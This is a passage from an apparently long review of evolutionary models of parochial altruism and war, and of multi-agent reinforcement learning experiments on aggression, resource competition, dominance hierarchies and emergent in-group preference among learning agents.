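In this model, evenly matched groups never fight. Two groups made up entirely of parochial altruists are certain to be hostile, but Δ is zero, so no war can start. Choi and Bowles built this in because humans and other primates tend to avoid damaging fights between equals. Because this is an assumption, the simulation can't count as evidence for it.

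The rule resembles Wrangham's imbalance of power, but outnumbering the enemy does not make an attack safer in this model, because a fighter has a 14 per cent chance of dying however lopsided the war is. That risk is a large part of why fighting counts as altruism in the model.

### Long spells of war and peace

The simulated population was usually either peaceful or warlike. When it was peaceful, about 4 per cent of people were parochial altruists and 24 per cent of meetings were hostile. When it was warlike, two-thirds were parochial altruists, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and war killed 3.6 per cent of the population each generation. The change from peace to war could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars were most frequent when parochial altruists made up between 40 and 70 per cent of the population. Above that range, groups were often too evenly matched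 to fight.

In most circumstances a parochial altruist would have left more offspring by being some other type, even after accounting for the group's greater risk of losing a war. The trait persisted because groups with many parochial altruists mostly fought and beat groups with fewer, so the benefits of victory went largely to other parochial altruists. Tolerant people gained in a similar way in peacetime, since groups tended to cooperate when both had many tolerant members.

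This mechanism works only if groups differ from each other. When Choi and Bowles made groups larger or increased migration, the groups became more alike, and both parochial altruists and war deaths became rarer. Heavier losses among the defeated had the opposite effect. As the death rate of fighters rose, war deaths first increased and then fell, because too few fighters survived to keep wars going. Plausible changes in how much everyday altruism harmed the altruist and helped others made little difference.

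Agents that learn from their own rewards would usually stop fighting under these rules, since fighting lowers the fighter's own payoff. The simulated people, however, can't change their inherited traits, and the winners' children replace the people who are defeated. Competition between groups would not be enough to sustain fighting without these two features or others with the same effect.

### Starting wars and winning them

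A parochial altruist makes war more likely and helps to win it. Lehmann and Feldman (2008) treat these two effects as separate traits in *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*. In their mathematical model, a man's belligerence raises the chance that his group attacks another, and his bravery raises the chance that it wins. Both traits reduce his own chances of surviving or reproducing.

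The model rests on Hamilton's rule, under which a costly trait spreads if Rb > c. The net cost to the individual is c, the benefit to group-mates is b, and R is their relatedness, or how much more likely they are than strangers to share the individual's genes. Relatedness builds up within a group if many people stay where they were born. The table applies the formula for large groups to groups of 50 men and 50 women. It assumes that a group attacks with probability 0.2 each generation, that half of attacks succeed, and that conquerors take half the places in the defeated group. Each entry is the highest cost at which the trait can spread, divided by how much the trait raises the group's chance of attacking (for belligerence) or winning (for bravery).

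| | 10% migrate | 25% migrate |
|---|---|---|
| Belligerence | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Bravery | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Bravery can evolve despite a greater loss of fitness, because it helps in defence as well as attack, whereas belligerence brings no benefit if the attack fails. Both traits can evolve if victory brings either mates for the men or land on which the group's women can raise children. When the gain is land, the men can benefit only indirectly, through female relatives.

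Choi and Bowles had argued that favouring close kin played no part in their results, since their groups were large and people moved and mated at random. Lehmann and Feldman reply that limited migration makes group-mates related even if nobody recognises kin, and that selection for belligerence is much weaker in their equations when they set relatedness to zero. The two accounts are compatible, because Choi and Bowles describe which groups meet and win, while relatedness measures how much the winners share the fighters' genes. Both accounts predict that migration and large groups weaken the effect.

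*The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery* (Lehmann, 2011) compares two forms of spoils. In the first, winners settle in the losers' territory and replace them. In the second, winners take resources home and raise more young for one generation. Selection for belligerence and bravery was stronger in the first case. The Ngogo chimpanzees, who took land and then had more surviving infants, do not fit either case exactly. Their own community grew, as in the second case, but they kept the land for longer than a generation.

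### Raiders and producers

People can also go to war for food or livestock. In *Evolution of warfare by resource raiding favors polymorphism in belligerence and bravery*, Mullon and Lehmann (2022) model groups whose members produce a common pool of resources that other groups may raid. Individuals inherit four traits: how much they contribute to the pool, how inclined they are to raid, how much effort they put into attack, and how much they put into defence. Successful raiders take the victims' whole pool and share it equally.

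Raiding begins to spread when ωB > c₁, where ω is the attackers' chance of winning, B is the value of the pool, and c₁ is the harm a group suffers from one fight. The pool must be valuable enough to raid, so cooperation within groups has to come first. If fighting twice in a generation, once as attacker and once as defender, does a group no more than twice the harm of fighting once, every group ends up trying to raid.

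If it is more than double, the population often splits into "hawks", which favour raids and invest in attack, and "doves", which do neither. When hawks are rare, they do well because their groups raid groups made up mostly of doves. As hawks become common, their groups are more likely to both attack and be attacked in the same generation, and the extra loss of fitness gives doves the advantage. Most groups contain both types in varying proportions. If everyone moves to a random group each generation, the differences between groups mostly disappear, and so does the clear split between hawks and doves.

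In the basic version of the model, hawks and doves contribute about equally to the common pool and to defence, so those willing to attack outsiders are no more helpful in producing food. If being good at fighting makes a person worse at producing, hawks contribute little to the pool but fight for it, and doves produce most of the food. Hawks still make a sacrifice for their group when they raid, since everyone shares the loot, but they are no longer the generous group members that the term "parochial altruist" suggests.

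In the model, more cooperation within groups does not always make a population better off. Higher relatedness increases both helping and raiding. When attacking takes few resources, the losses from raiding outweigh the gains from helping, and average payoffs fall.

### Scarce water and a calculated decision to fight

These models have no landscape, so they can't distinguish a shortage of food from food concentrated in a few places. In *The Evolution of Tribalism*, Seltzer (2019) simulated herders in an environment based on the drylands of East Africa. Pasture grows widely, but water exists only at scattered wells, and seasons and droughts change the supply of both. Herders inherit a tendency to cooperate with their tribe, but not hostility. When tribes meet, one starts a fight if its members can expect healthier herds from fighting than from sharing. The most cooperative members are the most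 likely to die.

A tribe's fighting power is its cohesion times its size, divided by its members' average distance from the battle, all raised to an exponent L. Doubling a tribe's size doubles its fighting power when L = 1 and quadruples it when L = 2, the value that represents fighters who can coordinate their attacks.

Raising a population's cooperation from none to complete increased the number of conflicts by about 1.4 standard deviations. War had a less consistent effect on cooperation. On average, it reduced cooperation slightly because it killed cooperators. But where wells were few and tribes could coordinate, more war was associated with more cooperation, since a united tribe could seize a well and keep others out.

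The results only partly support Seltzer's conclusion that scarcity increases conflict. Fewer wells meant more fighting in every version of the analysis, but the frequency and severity of droughts had no clear effect. Herds that needed more water were linked to more conflict in the simplest version and to less in the others. The sample also leaves out the harshest worlds. Of five million runs, only 18,235 lasted the required 10,000 time steps, and in most of the others everyone died. Still, the simulation produced frequent joint violence between groups without any inherited hostility. The herders fought when they expected to gain, so this violence would fail the test of persisting when it no longer brings a gain.

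### Competition between groups without violence

Groups can also compete without fighting. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (Cooney, Levin and colleagues, 2022) models groups whose members play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors become more common within each group, but groups with high average payoffs are more likely to spread, either by replacing other groups or because other groups copy their mix of behaviour. The parameter λ measures the strength of competition among groups relative to competition within them.

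Cooperation survives in the long run only if λ exceeds a threshold:

λ* = θ × (defector's advantage among cooperators) ÷ (advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group)

The factor θ is larger when highly cooperative groups are rarer at the start. It equals 1 if every mix of cooperators and defectors is equally common. Suppose a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to give the other player 3. A defector among cooperators then gains 1 by keeping that unit, while each member of a group of cooperators earns 2 more than each member of a group of defectors. With θ = 1, the threshold is ½.

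Above the threshold, the average payoff is

(λ*/λ) × all-defector payoff + (1 − λ*/λ) × all-cooperator payoff.

In the example, full cooperation would bring an average payoff of 2. The average payoff is 1 with λ = 1 and 1.8 with λ = 5. Competition among groups raises cooperation, but at any finite strength of competition the average payoff stays below 2.

In some games, a group does best with a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Even unlimited competition among groups then cannot raise the average payoff above that of an all-cooperator group, which is lower than the best mixture would earn. Cooney and colleagues call this effect the shadow of lower-level selection. It arises because individuals in a cooperative group can still gain by defecting.

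No agent in this model harms an outsider, although one group may replace another. Competition between groups can therefore favour cooperation without favouring aggression. Whether it also favours aggression depends on how groups succeed, for example by producing more or by taking from others.

### From the simulation to the human past

Choi and Bowles say they have shown only that a genetic predisposition to war could have evolved in humans together with altruism, not that humans have such a predisposition. How likely it is to have evolved this way depends on the conditions they assumed.

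The model uses groups of 26 adults of one generation, or about 78 people with the other generations included, to represent three allied bands of foragers. Its migration rate comes from observations of hunter-gatherers. The simulated war deaths seem modest, since estimates from ethnography and archaeology are more than three times as high. But Fry and Söderberg argue that war was rare among mobile foragers, which casts doubt on those estimates. If the real toll was lower, the model would have less room for error.

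Group extinction is a stronger assumption. Under the standard settings, a defeat kills the entire losing group if the two groups' shares of parochial altruists differ by 0.4, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. But Choi and Bowles think most early conflict consisted of occasional clashes with few casualties. One war in the model could represent a generation of such clashes, but only if together they led to one group replacing the other. Raids that kill a few people and leave the rest in place would produce much weaker selection.

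Migration could also weaken selection. If people often married or moved into neighbouring groups, the groups would become more alike, and a victory would do less to spread the fighters' genes. But some of Choi and Bowles's assumptions made altruism harder to evolve. They kept group size fixed, so generous groups could grow only by conquest, and they did not let altruists seek each other out.

The model also assumes that fighting leaves fighters worse off. De Dreu and Triki (2022), in *Intergroup conflict*, describe how groups can change this by giving fighters a larger share of the spoils, rewarding them with status, or punishing those who stay behind. Among the Turkana, for instance, men recruit reluctant raiders by promising them a good share of the spoils. Where these incentives outweigh the risk, people can join a raid without being altruists. Altruism can also be explained without war.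 *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* notes rival theories that trace human cooperation to shared childcare or to the demands of foraging.

In *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write that most scholars now find the genetic version of the model implausible because of the assumptions it relies on. They think a cultural version may still hold, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. That version avoids some of the difficulties, because defeated people can adopt the winners' customs without dying and newcomers can learn the customs of the group they join. But it would explain how people acquire hostility in some conditions, not why they would be born with it.

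### Do the two traits belong together?

Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of parochial altruism. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, describes it as a motivation to help insiders at personal cost "while not benefitting or even harming" outsiders. This covers both people who only favour insiders and people who are hostile to outsiders.

Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) review ten studies in *Parochial Altruism*. They accept that it is logically possible for altruism and hostility to outsiders to evolve together, but call the evidence for the model's assumptions mixed. They cite critical work, including a 2016 article by Toshio Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune on whether parochial altruism explains modern human group psychology. One of the ten studies found that people who were more prosocial in general were no more inclined to favour their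 own group. In another, *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, Silva and Mace measured charitable giving in Northern Ireland before, during and after sectarian riots. Donations fell during the violence, even to institutions of the donor's own community, although the theory suggests that conflict should strengthen generosity towards insiders. Pisor and Ross (2024), in *Parochial altruism*, also report that the link between favouritism and hostility varies widely between individuals, situations and groups.

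Defenders of the theory can cite Cacault and colleagues' *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, which found that participants helped their own group at the expense of a defenceless one even when they could have helped it just as much without doing harm. This is hard to explain as self-defence. But *Parochial reciprocity* (2023) reports an experiment in which people paid to help their own group and could harm another at no extra cost. Those who valued their own group more were no more likely to do so. People did harm when they expected the other group to attack, and only if that group was able to. These results suggest that some people harm outsiders without provocation, but that strong attachment to a group doesn't distinguish them from other people.

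However, a weak link between altruism and parochialism in individuals doesn't refute Choi and Bowles's model. In their simulation, people inherit the two traits separately. The model predicts that both will become common in the same population, which can happen even if altruists are no more parochial than the people around them.

Böhm and colleagues tested the traits separately in five studies with 1,121 participants. They describe a person's preferences with the formula

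u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ that of an insider and xₒ that of an outsider. Altruism means that α is above zero. In-group favouritism means that γ is below α, while out-group hate requires γ to be below zero. A person can thus favour insiders and still care about outsiders. To measure altruism, the researchers had participants divide money between themselves and an insider. To measure parochialism, they had them divide it between an insider and an outsider, with nothing for themselves.

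In one study, 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could keep money or put it into a pool that helped their own side and harmed the other. Altruism and parochialism each predicted larger contributions, as the theory requires. Altruism, parochialism, age and gender together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in contributions. But the pool was the only way to help one's own side, so altruists with no ill will towards the other side also had a reason to contribute.

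The more altruistic fans tended to be less parochial. Across all five studies, 43 per cent of the measurements combined altruism with equal concern for both groups, and only 14 per cent combined it with mild parochialism. In the simulation, tolerant altruists are rare in both war and peace. Dividing small sums of money differs greatly from risking death in battle, but these figures give little support to the idea that only the two stable combinations are likely to last.

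Parochialism also varied with the out-group, whereas a parochial person in the simulation is equally hostile to all outsiders. Ross and Pisor found a possible reason in Afrocolombian and Emberá communities in Colombia. In *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025), they report that parochial altruism differed between communities and between individuals in the same community. Where it appeared, it seemed to follow from people's views about which group was in greater economic need, not from group identity itself.

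## When individual learners attack each other over resources

Learning agents can stop fighting when it does not benefit them, unlike the people in Choi and Bowles's simulation. Researchers have studied when these agents attack by using simple computer games in which agents gather food and can disable each other.

### The Gathering experiment

Leibo and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2017 with a game called Gathering, which puts two agents on a grid with a patch of apples. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and the apple reappears after a set number of steps. Each agent sees the part of the grid in front of it and to its sides. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam in a straight line. An agent hit twice leaves the game for a set time. The hits themselves bring no reward or penalty to either agent.

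The researchers varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit agent stayed away. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in play, since an agent alone has nobody to shoot at. Missed shots counted as much as hits.

Agents fired most when apples were slow to return or when a hit agent stayed away for a long time. This pattern appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose.

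Aggression increases with the length of the victim's absence, which Leibo and colleagues call "conflict-cost". The absence harms the victim but benefits the attacker, which has the apples to itself in the meantime. Suppose two agents share a patch that yields one apple every four steps, so that each gets one every eight steps. An attack takes eight steps of chasing and aiming, during which the attacker collects nothing and so loses one apple. If the victim is then away for eight steps, the attacker gains one extra apple and breaks even. If the victim is away for 80 steps, the attacker gains ten extra apples for the one it lost.

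The same example shows why abundant resources reduce aggression. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the agent gets no extra apples while its rival is gone, however long that is.

An attacker in Gathering risks little, as under the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, but here that is because it loses only the time it takes to fire. Holding fire can be more dangerous, because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each has some time alone with them.

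Leibo and colleagues estimated these payoffs by treating a whole policy as a single move. They took policies that had become peaceful when resources were plentiful and policies that had become aggressive when resources were scarce, matched them against each other in many versions of the game, and averaged the rewards. Where the averages met the conditions for a social dilemma, the game was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both greed and fear as motives to attack. Some of these matches put trained attackers in games where attacking might no longer increase their reward, but the matches were meant to measure payoffs, so they don't establish whether the attacks would have persisted.

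### Patience, memory and network size

The researchers then varied the learners' discount factor, γ. Agents with a γ closer to 1, which are more patient, attacked more readily. In the example with the 80-step absence, the attacker gives up apples during the first eight steps and gains extra ones over the next 80. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss is about 1.0 apple and the discounted gain about 6.4. With γ = 0.9, the loss is about 0.7 and the gain only about 0.5, so the same attack isn't worthwhile. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

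Leibo and colleagues found that agents attacked less when they learned from a store of one million steps of past experience rather than 100,000. They suggest that the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, which made attacks less rewarding.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf close enough receives a reward, which is higher if both are there. Wolves can cooperate by meeting first and then hunting together, or by one finding the prey and waiting for the other. Wolves with larger networks hunted together more often.

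Leibo and colleagues explain the contrast by the difficulty of each skill. Attacking is harder than gathering peacefully because an attacker has to aim at a moving target, while a peaceful gatherer can attend to the apples and mostly ignore its rival. Hunting cooperatively is harder than hunting alone because a wolf has to keep track of its partner as well as the prey. In each game, the larger network helps with the harder skill. Two games and two network sizes are a narrow basis for a general rule, but the result does show that more capable learners are not always more aggressive.

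The 2017 agents had neural networks that were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. Researchers still use Gathering, mostly to test ways of getting agents to cooperate. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the agents' policies. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) uses a four-player version. Apples return on a fixed schedule in both, so neither study retests the original finding about scarcity. Both describe aggression in the game as a waste of time that lowers the agents' total reward.

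### When the food supply can collapse

Fighting affects the total harvest differently when gatherers can destroy the supply. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 agents on a grid where new apples grow only near existing ones. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 per cent chance of regrowing an apple if more than four are nearby, 5 per cent if there are three or four, and 1 per cent if there are one or two. Once agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the next episode, when the game restarts after about 1,000 steps.

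A single hit puts an agent out for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. Groups went through three phases:

- **Naivety.** For about 900 episodes apples remained plentiful. The agents found no benefit in firing and quickly stopped.
- **Tragedy.** The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the patches. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.
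- **Maturity.** From about episode 1,500, agents discovered that hitting a rival when apples were very scarce left more for themselves. They later began to attack when apples were more plentiful too. The total harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because agents that were out of play could not pick apples, which gave the patches time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of an episode. In Gathering, by contrast, apples return on a timer whatever the agents do, so removing a gatherer does not help the apples regrow.

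Even when resources are plentiful, attacking a rival early still protects future harvests, because a full patch can be bare a few hundred steps later. The spread of attacks from scarcity to plenty therefore does not show that aggression persists as a habit after it stops being useful.

The agents also fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, whatever the others did, an agent earned more by using a policy that fired, so the only equilibrium was for every agent to fire. But average reward was highest when seven of the agents did not fire. Once more than five agents were peaceful, each additional agent that stopped firing helped the remaining attackers and hurt the other peaceful agents.

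### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the 12 agents to see whether it would keep others out of an area. That agent took over a small territory, kept rivals away and harvested sustainably inside it. The unarmed agents roamed more widely, exhausted most of the map and each collected fewer apples than the armed agent. Excluding others thus benefited the armed agent and gave it a reason to conserve the apples in its territory.

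In another experiment, all the agents had the beam, but walls divided the apples into four regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard its region's entrance could take most of the rewards for a long time. Its lead eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but lasted if one was richer than the others. Early learners had no such advantage on maps with more entrances or no walls. Agents with identical abilities can therefore end up with very unequal rewards because one happened to learn first.

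Later results suggest that conflict does not reliably keep a shared supply from running out. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, included versions of this game in Melting Pot, a suite of test environments. They trained agents with three learning algorithms for a billion steps each. The table gives the average reward per agent, with a range where the algorithms differed. "Shared reward" means that each agent learned from the group's average reward rather than its own reward.

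| | Random actions | Own reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 30 | 16 | 51–66 |
| Rooms that one agent can defend | 0.3 | 51–99 | 17–28 |

On open ground, agents that learned from their own reward did worse than agents acting at random, although they could knock each other out. They did not recover as agents did in the 2017 game. The newer game differs in several ways, including slower regrowth and 16 players, so this isn't strictly a failed replication. But it does mean that learning agents don't always go through a peaceful start, a collapse and a violent recovery.

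The results from the rooms support the 2017 finding about territory, since agents that could guard their own apples had a reason not to exhaust them. Sharing rewards helped on open ground but did harm in the rooms. Leibo and colleagues note that a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped. Sharing may also weaken the motive to guard a room, because an agent that benefits from everyone's apples loses less when others take its own.

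Another possible remedy is reputation, which *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) adds to the same kind of game. Agents follow fixed rules to form opinions of others whose good or bad behaviour they see, and they exchange these opinions with agents within a set distance. An agent's own reputation then affects its reward. Spreading opinions led to larger harvests and more peaceful, sustainable behaviour. This shows that changing the agents' incentives can reduce attacks, but not that agents rewarded only for apples would learn restraint.

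### Learning beside aggressors

So far, the food supply has made agents aggressive, but the other agents they learn with may matter too. One Melting Pot game, Territory: Rooms, starts nine agents in separate rooms whose walls are the resource. An agent claims a piece of wall by touching it or by colouring it with a claiming beam. After 100 steps, the piece starts to give its owner a 1 per cent chance of a reward at each step.

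Agents also have a destructive beam. Two hits permanently destroy a piece of wall, which opens the way into the next room. An agent hit by the beam is out for the rest of the episode, and everything it claimed becomes free for others to take. Agents can easily divide the rooms peacefully, since each can keep its own. But an agent that goes out to invade leaves its room undefended. This gives a neighbour a reason to invade in turn, so one attack can set off many others.

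For one set of tests, Leibo and colleagues needed opponents that would attack. They gave some agents extra reward for extremely aggressive and destructive firing, and trained other agents alongside them with only the game's normal reward. The normal-reward agents also became fairly aggressive, though they still focused mainly on claiming territory. These normal-reward agents then served as opponents for agents that had trained elsewhere.

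This suggests that aggression can spread from agents rewarded for it to agents that are not. The evidence is thin, because the study describes the behaviour in words and gives no attack rate for a comparison group trained without aggressors. The attacks also have an ordinary explanation, since striking first can protect a room from neighbours that are likely to attack, and fallen neighbours leave territory behind.

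The test scores fit that explanation. Agents trained among themselves with A3C, a standard learning algorithm, earned an average of 236, but they earned 186 when one aggressive agent joined them. A single such agent placed as a newcomer among eight aggressors earned only 27. An agent that trained among the same eight aggressors learned to earn 273, more than the agents trained among themselves. Leibo and colleagues say the best strategy among aggressors is often to wait for a battle and then move into the empty rooms.

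The aggressive opponents also stayed aggressive when they met unfamiliar agents, so this experiment comes closest of these to testing whether aggression persists. However, their weights were frozen, and invading an unfamiliar agent's room may still have earned them reward.

### Individual attackers without groups

These attacks clearly count as harm, but few of them could count as joint. In Gathering, each victim has only one possible attacker. In the commons game, several agents could have fired at the same rival, but Perolat and colleagues measured peace only by how much time agents spent out of play, which doesn't show whether their attackers coordinated.

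The agents in the commons game could not have chosen victims by group either. Each saw itself in blue and every other agent in red, with nothing to mark some rivals as insiders and others as outsiders.

Wolfpack comes closer to joint harm, because two wolves chase and catch a third player. But the rules specify which player is prey and reward its capture. The wolves never choose a victim, so their behavior resembles hunting more than a group raid.

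Agents also had difficulty cooperating in defence, which suggests that those that readily learn to fight alone do not automatically form alliances. In one Melting Pot game, each room full of apples has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together and rely on each other not to overharvest. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents rarely learned to do this, so they created reliable partners for the tests by training agents with a penalty for crossing the middle of the room. Each of these agents guarded one entrance and picked apples only on its own side.

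### Settled ranks

In many animal groups, lower-ranking individuals regularly give way to higher-ranking ones over resources, which saves both sides from fighting. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues tested whether learning agents would develop similar ranks in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). Six agents met in random pairs and played Chicken, a game in which each player does best by pressing on while the other yields. The agents saw only which opponent they faced.

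| | Other yields | Other presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −2 |
| Press on | 5 | −10 |

If the opponent presses on with probability p, an agent averages 5 − 15p by pressing on and −2p by yielding. Pressing on is therefore better only if p is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent. If one agent happens to press on more often than that, its opponent does better by yielding, which in turn rewards the first agent for pressing on. A small early difference can therefore become a lasting pattern in which one agent presses on and the other yields.

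Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations. In each, every pair of agents settled into a stable relationship in which one pressed on and the other yielded. The populations formed 248 different hierarchies, so the rules had not determined which agents would dominate. Only 17 of these hierarchies contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C, and C dominating A.

These ranks depend on agents recognizing their opponents. The relationships weakened as more of the opponents' identities were replaced with random ones. An agent that does not know whom it faces cannot yield to one opponent and press on against another. The agents treated each other as individuals, though, so the experiment does not show discrimination by group.

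New agents could also learn an existing hierarchy. When two trained agents joined four untrained ones, a median of about 80 per cent of the relationships among the four newcomers matched those in the original population, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Trained agents kept pressing those they had dominated, which made resistance harmful. A newcomer that had to yield to them probably became more inclined to yield to other newcomers.

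The hierarchy is unequal, but with these payoffs it is also efficient. If one agent presses on and the other yields, the pair earns 3 in total, whereas two agents that both yield earn nothing. The game therefore does not meet the earlier definition of a social dilemma, which requires mutual cooperation to earn more than an even mix of exploiting and being exploited. Ranks might be less stable or less useful where sharing a resource is better for everyone.

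### Letting a rival take some

Animals with plenty of food sometimes let others take a share because it isn't worth defending. Anthropologists and biologists call this tolerated theft. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) found similar behavior among four agents that could not attack, punish or rob each other.

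The agents gathered fruit and greens in different corners of a grid. Eating both foods at once earned a reward of 1, and eating only one earned 0.1. At night, heavy penalties for staying in the dark drove the agents to a small campfire in the middle. They could put food down and pick it up, and in four of the five main trials they learned to trade this way in pairs. Each partner dropped some food, and then the two swapped places to collect what the other had left.

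The fifth trial went differently. One agent gathered both foods for itself, two gathered fruit, and one gathered greens. The greens gatherer could trade with only one fruit gatherer at a time, so it learned to drop some greens a short distance away first. One fruit gatherer went to collect them, which left the greens gatherer free to trade with the other.

To test whether dropping the greens served a purpose, Garbus and Pollack took control of the agent that dropped them and made it stop. The excluded agent then stood where the others needed to put their food and blocked the exchange. Dropping the greens had been preventing this interference. This resembles tolerated theft, although "bribe" might fit equally well, since the agent gave up food to protect a trade rather than because the food was hard to defend.

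Such concessions were uncommon, though they also appeared in three of ten further trials in which one food was more abundant than the other. Still, they show that agents can harm each other without a weapon and can sometimes avoid that harm by handing over food. Whether an agent loses less this way than by fighting depends on the game. In Gathering, agents have no way to hand over an apple, so they could not have learned to do this.

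### When the learning method is responsible

An experimenter who blames scarcity for an attack assumes that a different learner would also have attacked. The experimenter can check this by keeping the environment and payoffs fixed and changing only how the agents learn. In Gathering, this can be done by changing the size of an agent's network or how much experience it stores, but not by changing the discount factor, because that alters what the agent is trying to maximise.

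Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this kind of check to the Prisoner's Dilemma. They placed 900 agents on a grid, each playing with its four neighbours. One neural network chose the actions of all 900 and learned from their combined experience. Each agent's input was its own last action and those of its neighbours. Two cooperators each scored 1, and two defectors each scored 0. A defector facing a cooperator scored an extra D, for a total of 1 + D, while the cooperator scored −D.

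Weng and Lee varied D and exploration, which is how often agents tried actions that did not look best. With little exploration during training, cooperation remained high even when the payoffs favoured defection. With more exploration, cooperation fell under the same payoffs. Weng and Lee measured cooperation with learning switched off and exploration set to the same low level in every case, so random actions during measurement cannot explain the difference.

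Weng and Lee trace the collapse in cooperation to limits on what the network could represent. As exploration increased, its estimates of the values of cooperating and defecting converged until they were barely distinguishable. The network also could not distinguish a neighbour's defection under a stable policy from defection during exploration. When Weng and Lee added the current level of exploration and the progress of training to the network's input, cooperation no longer declined as exploration increased. Adding only one of the two helped less reliably.

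Another of their tests was less conclusive. They divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. Exploration then had a weaker effect, which they take as evidence that sharing one network contributed to the collapse. But the ten groups cooperated much less to begin with. The researchers set the threshold for collapse at 55 per cent cooperation for the single network and only 15 per cent for the groups. Separate networks therefore reduced the effect of exploration but did not remedy defection.

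This failure cannot explain the aggression in Gathering, where each agent had its own network. Defection here also doesn't involve an attack. Researchers could test whether the problem extends to violence by training the same agents with and without shared networks in games that have a beam. *SocialJax* already includes both kinds of training for agents that learn from their own rewards.

Scores in Territory: Rooms also differed between learning algorithms. Agents trained with V-MPO, a newer algorithm than A3C, earned only 54 on average among themselves, compared with 236 for A3C agents, under identical rules and with nearly identical networks. When the V-MPO agents learned from a shared reward, their average rose to 233, so they could divide the rooms productively. The scores measure rewards and not attacks, so they don't show whether the original V-MPO agents fought more or only claimed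 less.

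## Preferring one's own group without attacking the other

Agents in the commons game could not tell one group of rivals from another. Different colours or labels make this possible, and any preference agents then develop may lead them to favour their own group or to attack the other.

Suppose a player divides ten coins, giving seven to a teammate and three to a member of another team. This is in-group favouritism, but the outsider still gains three coins. A player who gives up one coin to destroy three of the outsider's, without provocation and with no benefit to the teammate, shows out-group hostility.

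When a player divides a fixed sum between a teammate and an outsider, every coin withheld from the outsider goes to the teammate, so the division alone doesn't show whether the player wants to help the teammate or hurt the outsider. To detect hostility, an experimenter has to let players harm the outsider without benefiting the teammate.

### Minimal groups

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that a trivial distinction is enough to make people favour a group. In experiments of this kind, psychologists sort participants into "minimal groups", for example by which abstract paintings they like, and then ask them to divide money between members of the two groups. Participants tend to favour their own group, even when they know the grouping is arbitrary. The effect seems to come mainly from good feelings about insiders rather than bad feelings about outsiders.

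Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, review rival explanations for group bias. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that humans evolved a coalition instinct, a specialised ability to detect alliances, because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Tajfel and John Turner thought that people raise their self-esteem by improving the standing of their group. Other psychologists regard group bias as a by-product of general learning. For instance, people tend to like what they encounter often, and most people encounter members of their own group more often than outsiders.

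Experiments on people cannot easily separate these explanations, because every participant has both an evolved brain and a lifetime of experience with groups, while a learning agent that starts with random weights has neither.

### Red and blue agents

Köster and colleagues trained eight red and eight blue agents, each with its own neural network and its own reward. The agents collect red, green or blue resources and then fire a beam at a partner who has also collected some. In Gathering the beam removed a rival, but here it completes an exchange that benefits both sides. The reward is proportional to

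a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the amounts of each resource that one agent holds, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the amounts its partner holds. Two agents with four green resources each get 16, while an agent with four green gets nothing from a partner with four red. Agents therefore do best when they collect the same things as their partners. Their own colour has no effect on the reward.

Agents trained in groups of eight in two versions of the game. In one version, all eight had the same colour. In the other, the mix ranged from all one colour to four of each. At regular intervals, the researchers copied an agent, froze the copy's weights and put it in a small area with two immobile agents, one red and one blue. An unbiased agent would choose its own colour half the time.

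Agents of both colours came to prefer their own colour. The preference was strongest when the two groups never met during training, and it shrank as the mixed games included more outsiders. When the groups had any contact, the preference also declined as training went on.

A simplified calculation shows how familiarity could produce this pattern. In the default mix of six and two, an agent plays alongside an average of 5.5 others of its own colour and 1.5 of the other colour. Suppose that every exchange is worth 1, and that the agent's estimate starts at zero and moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards 1 after each exchange. After n exchanges with a colour, its estimate for that colour is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

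| Exchanges with own colour | Exchanges with other colour | Estimate for own colour | Estimate for other colour |
|---|---|---|---|
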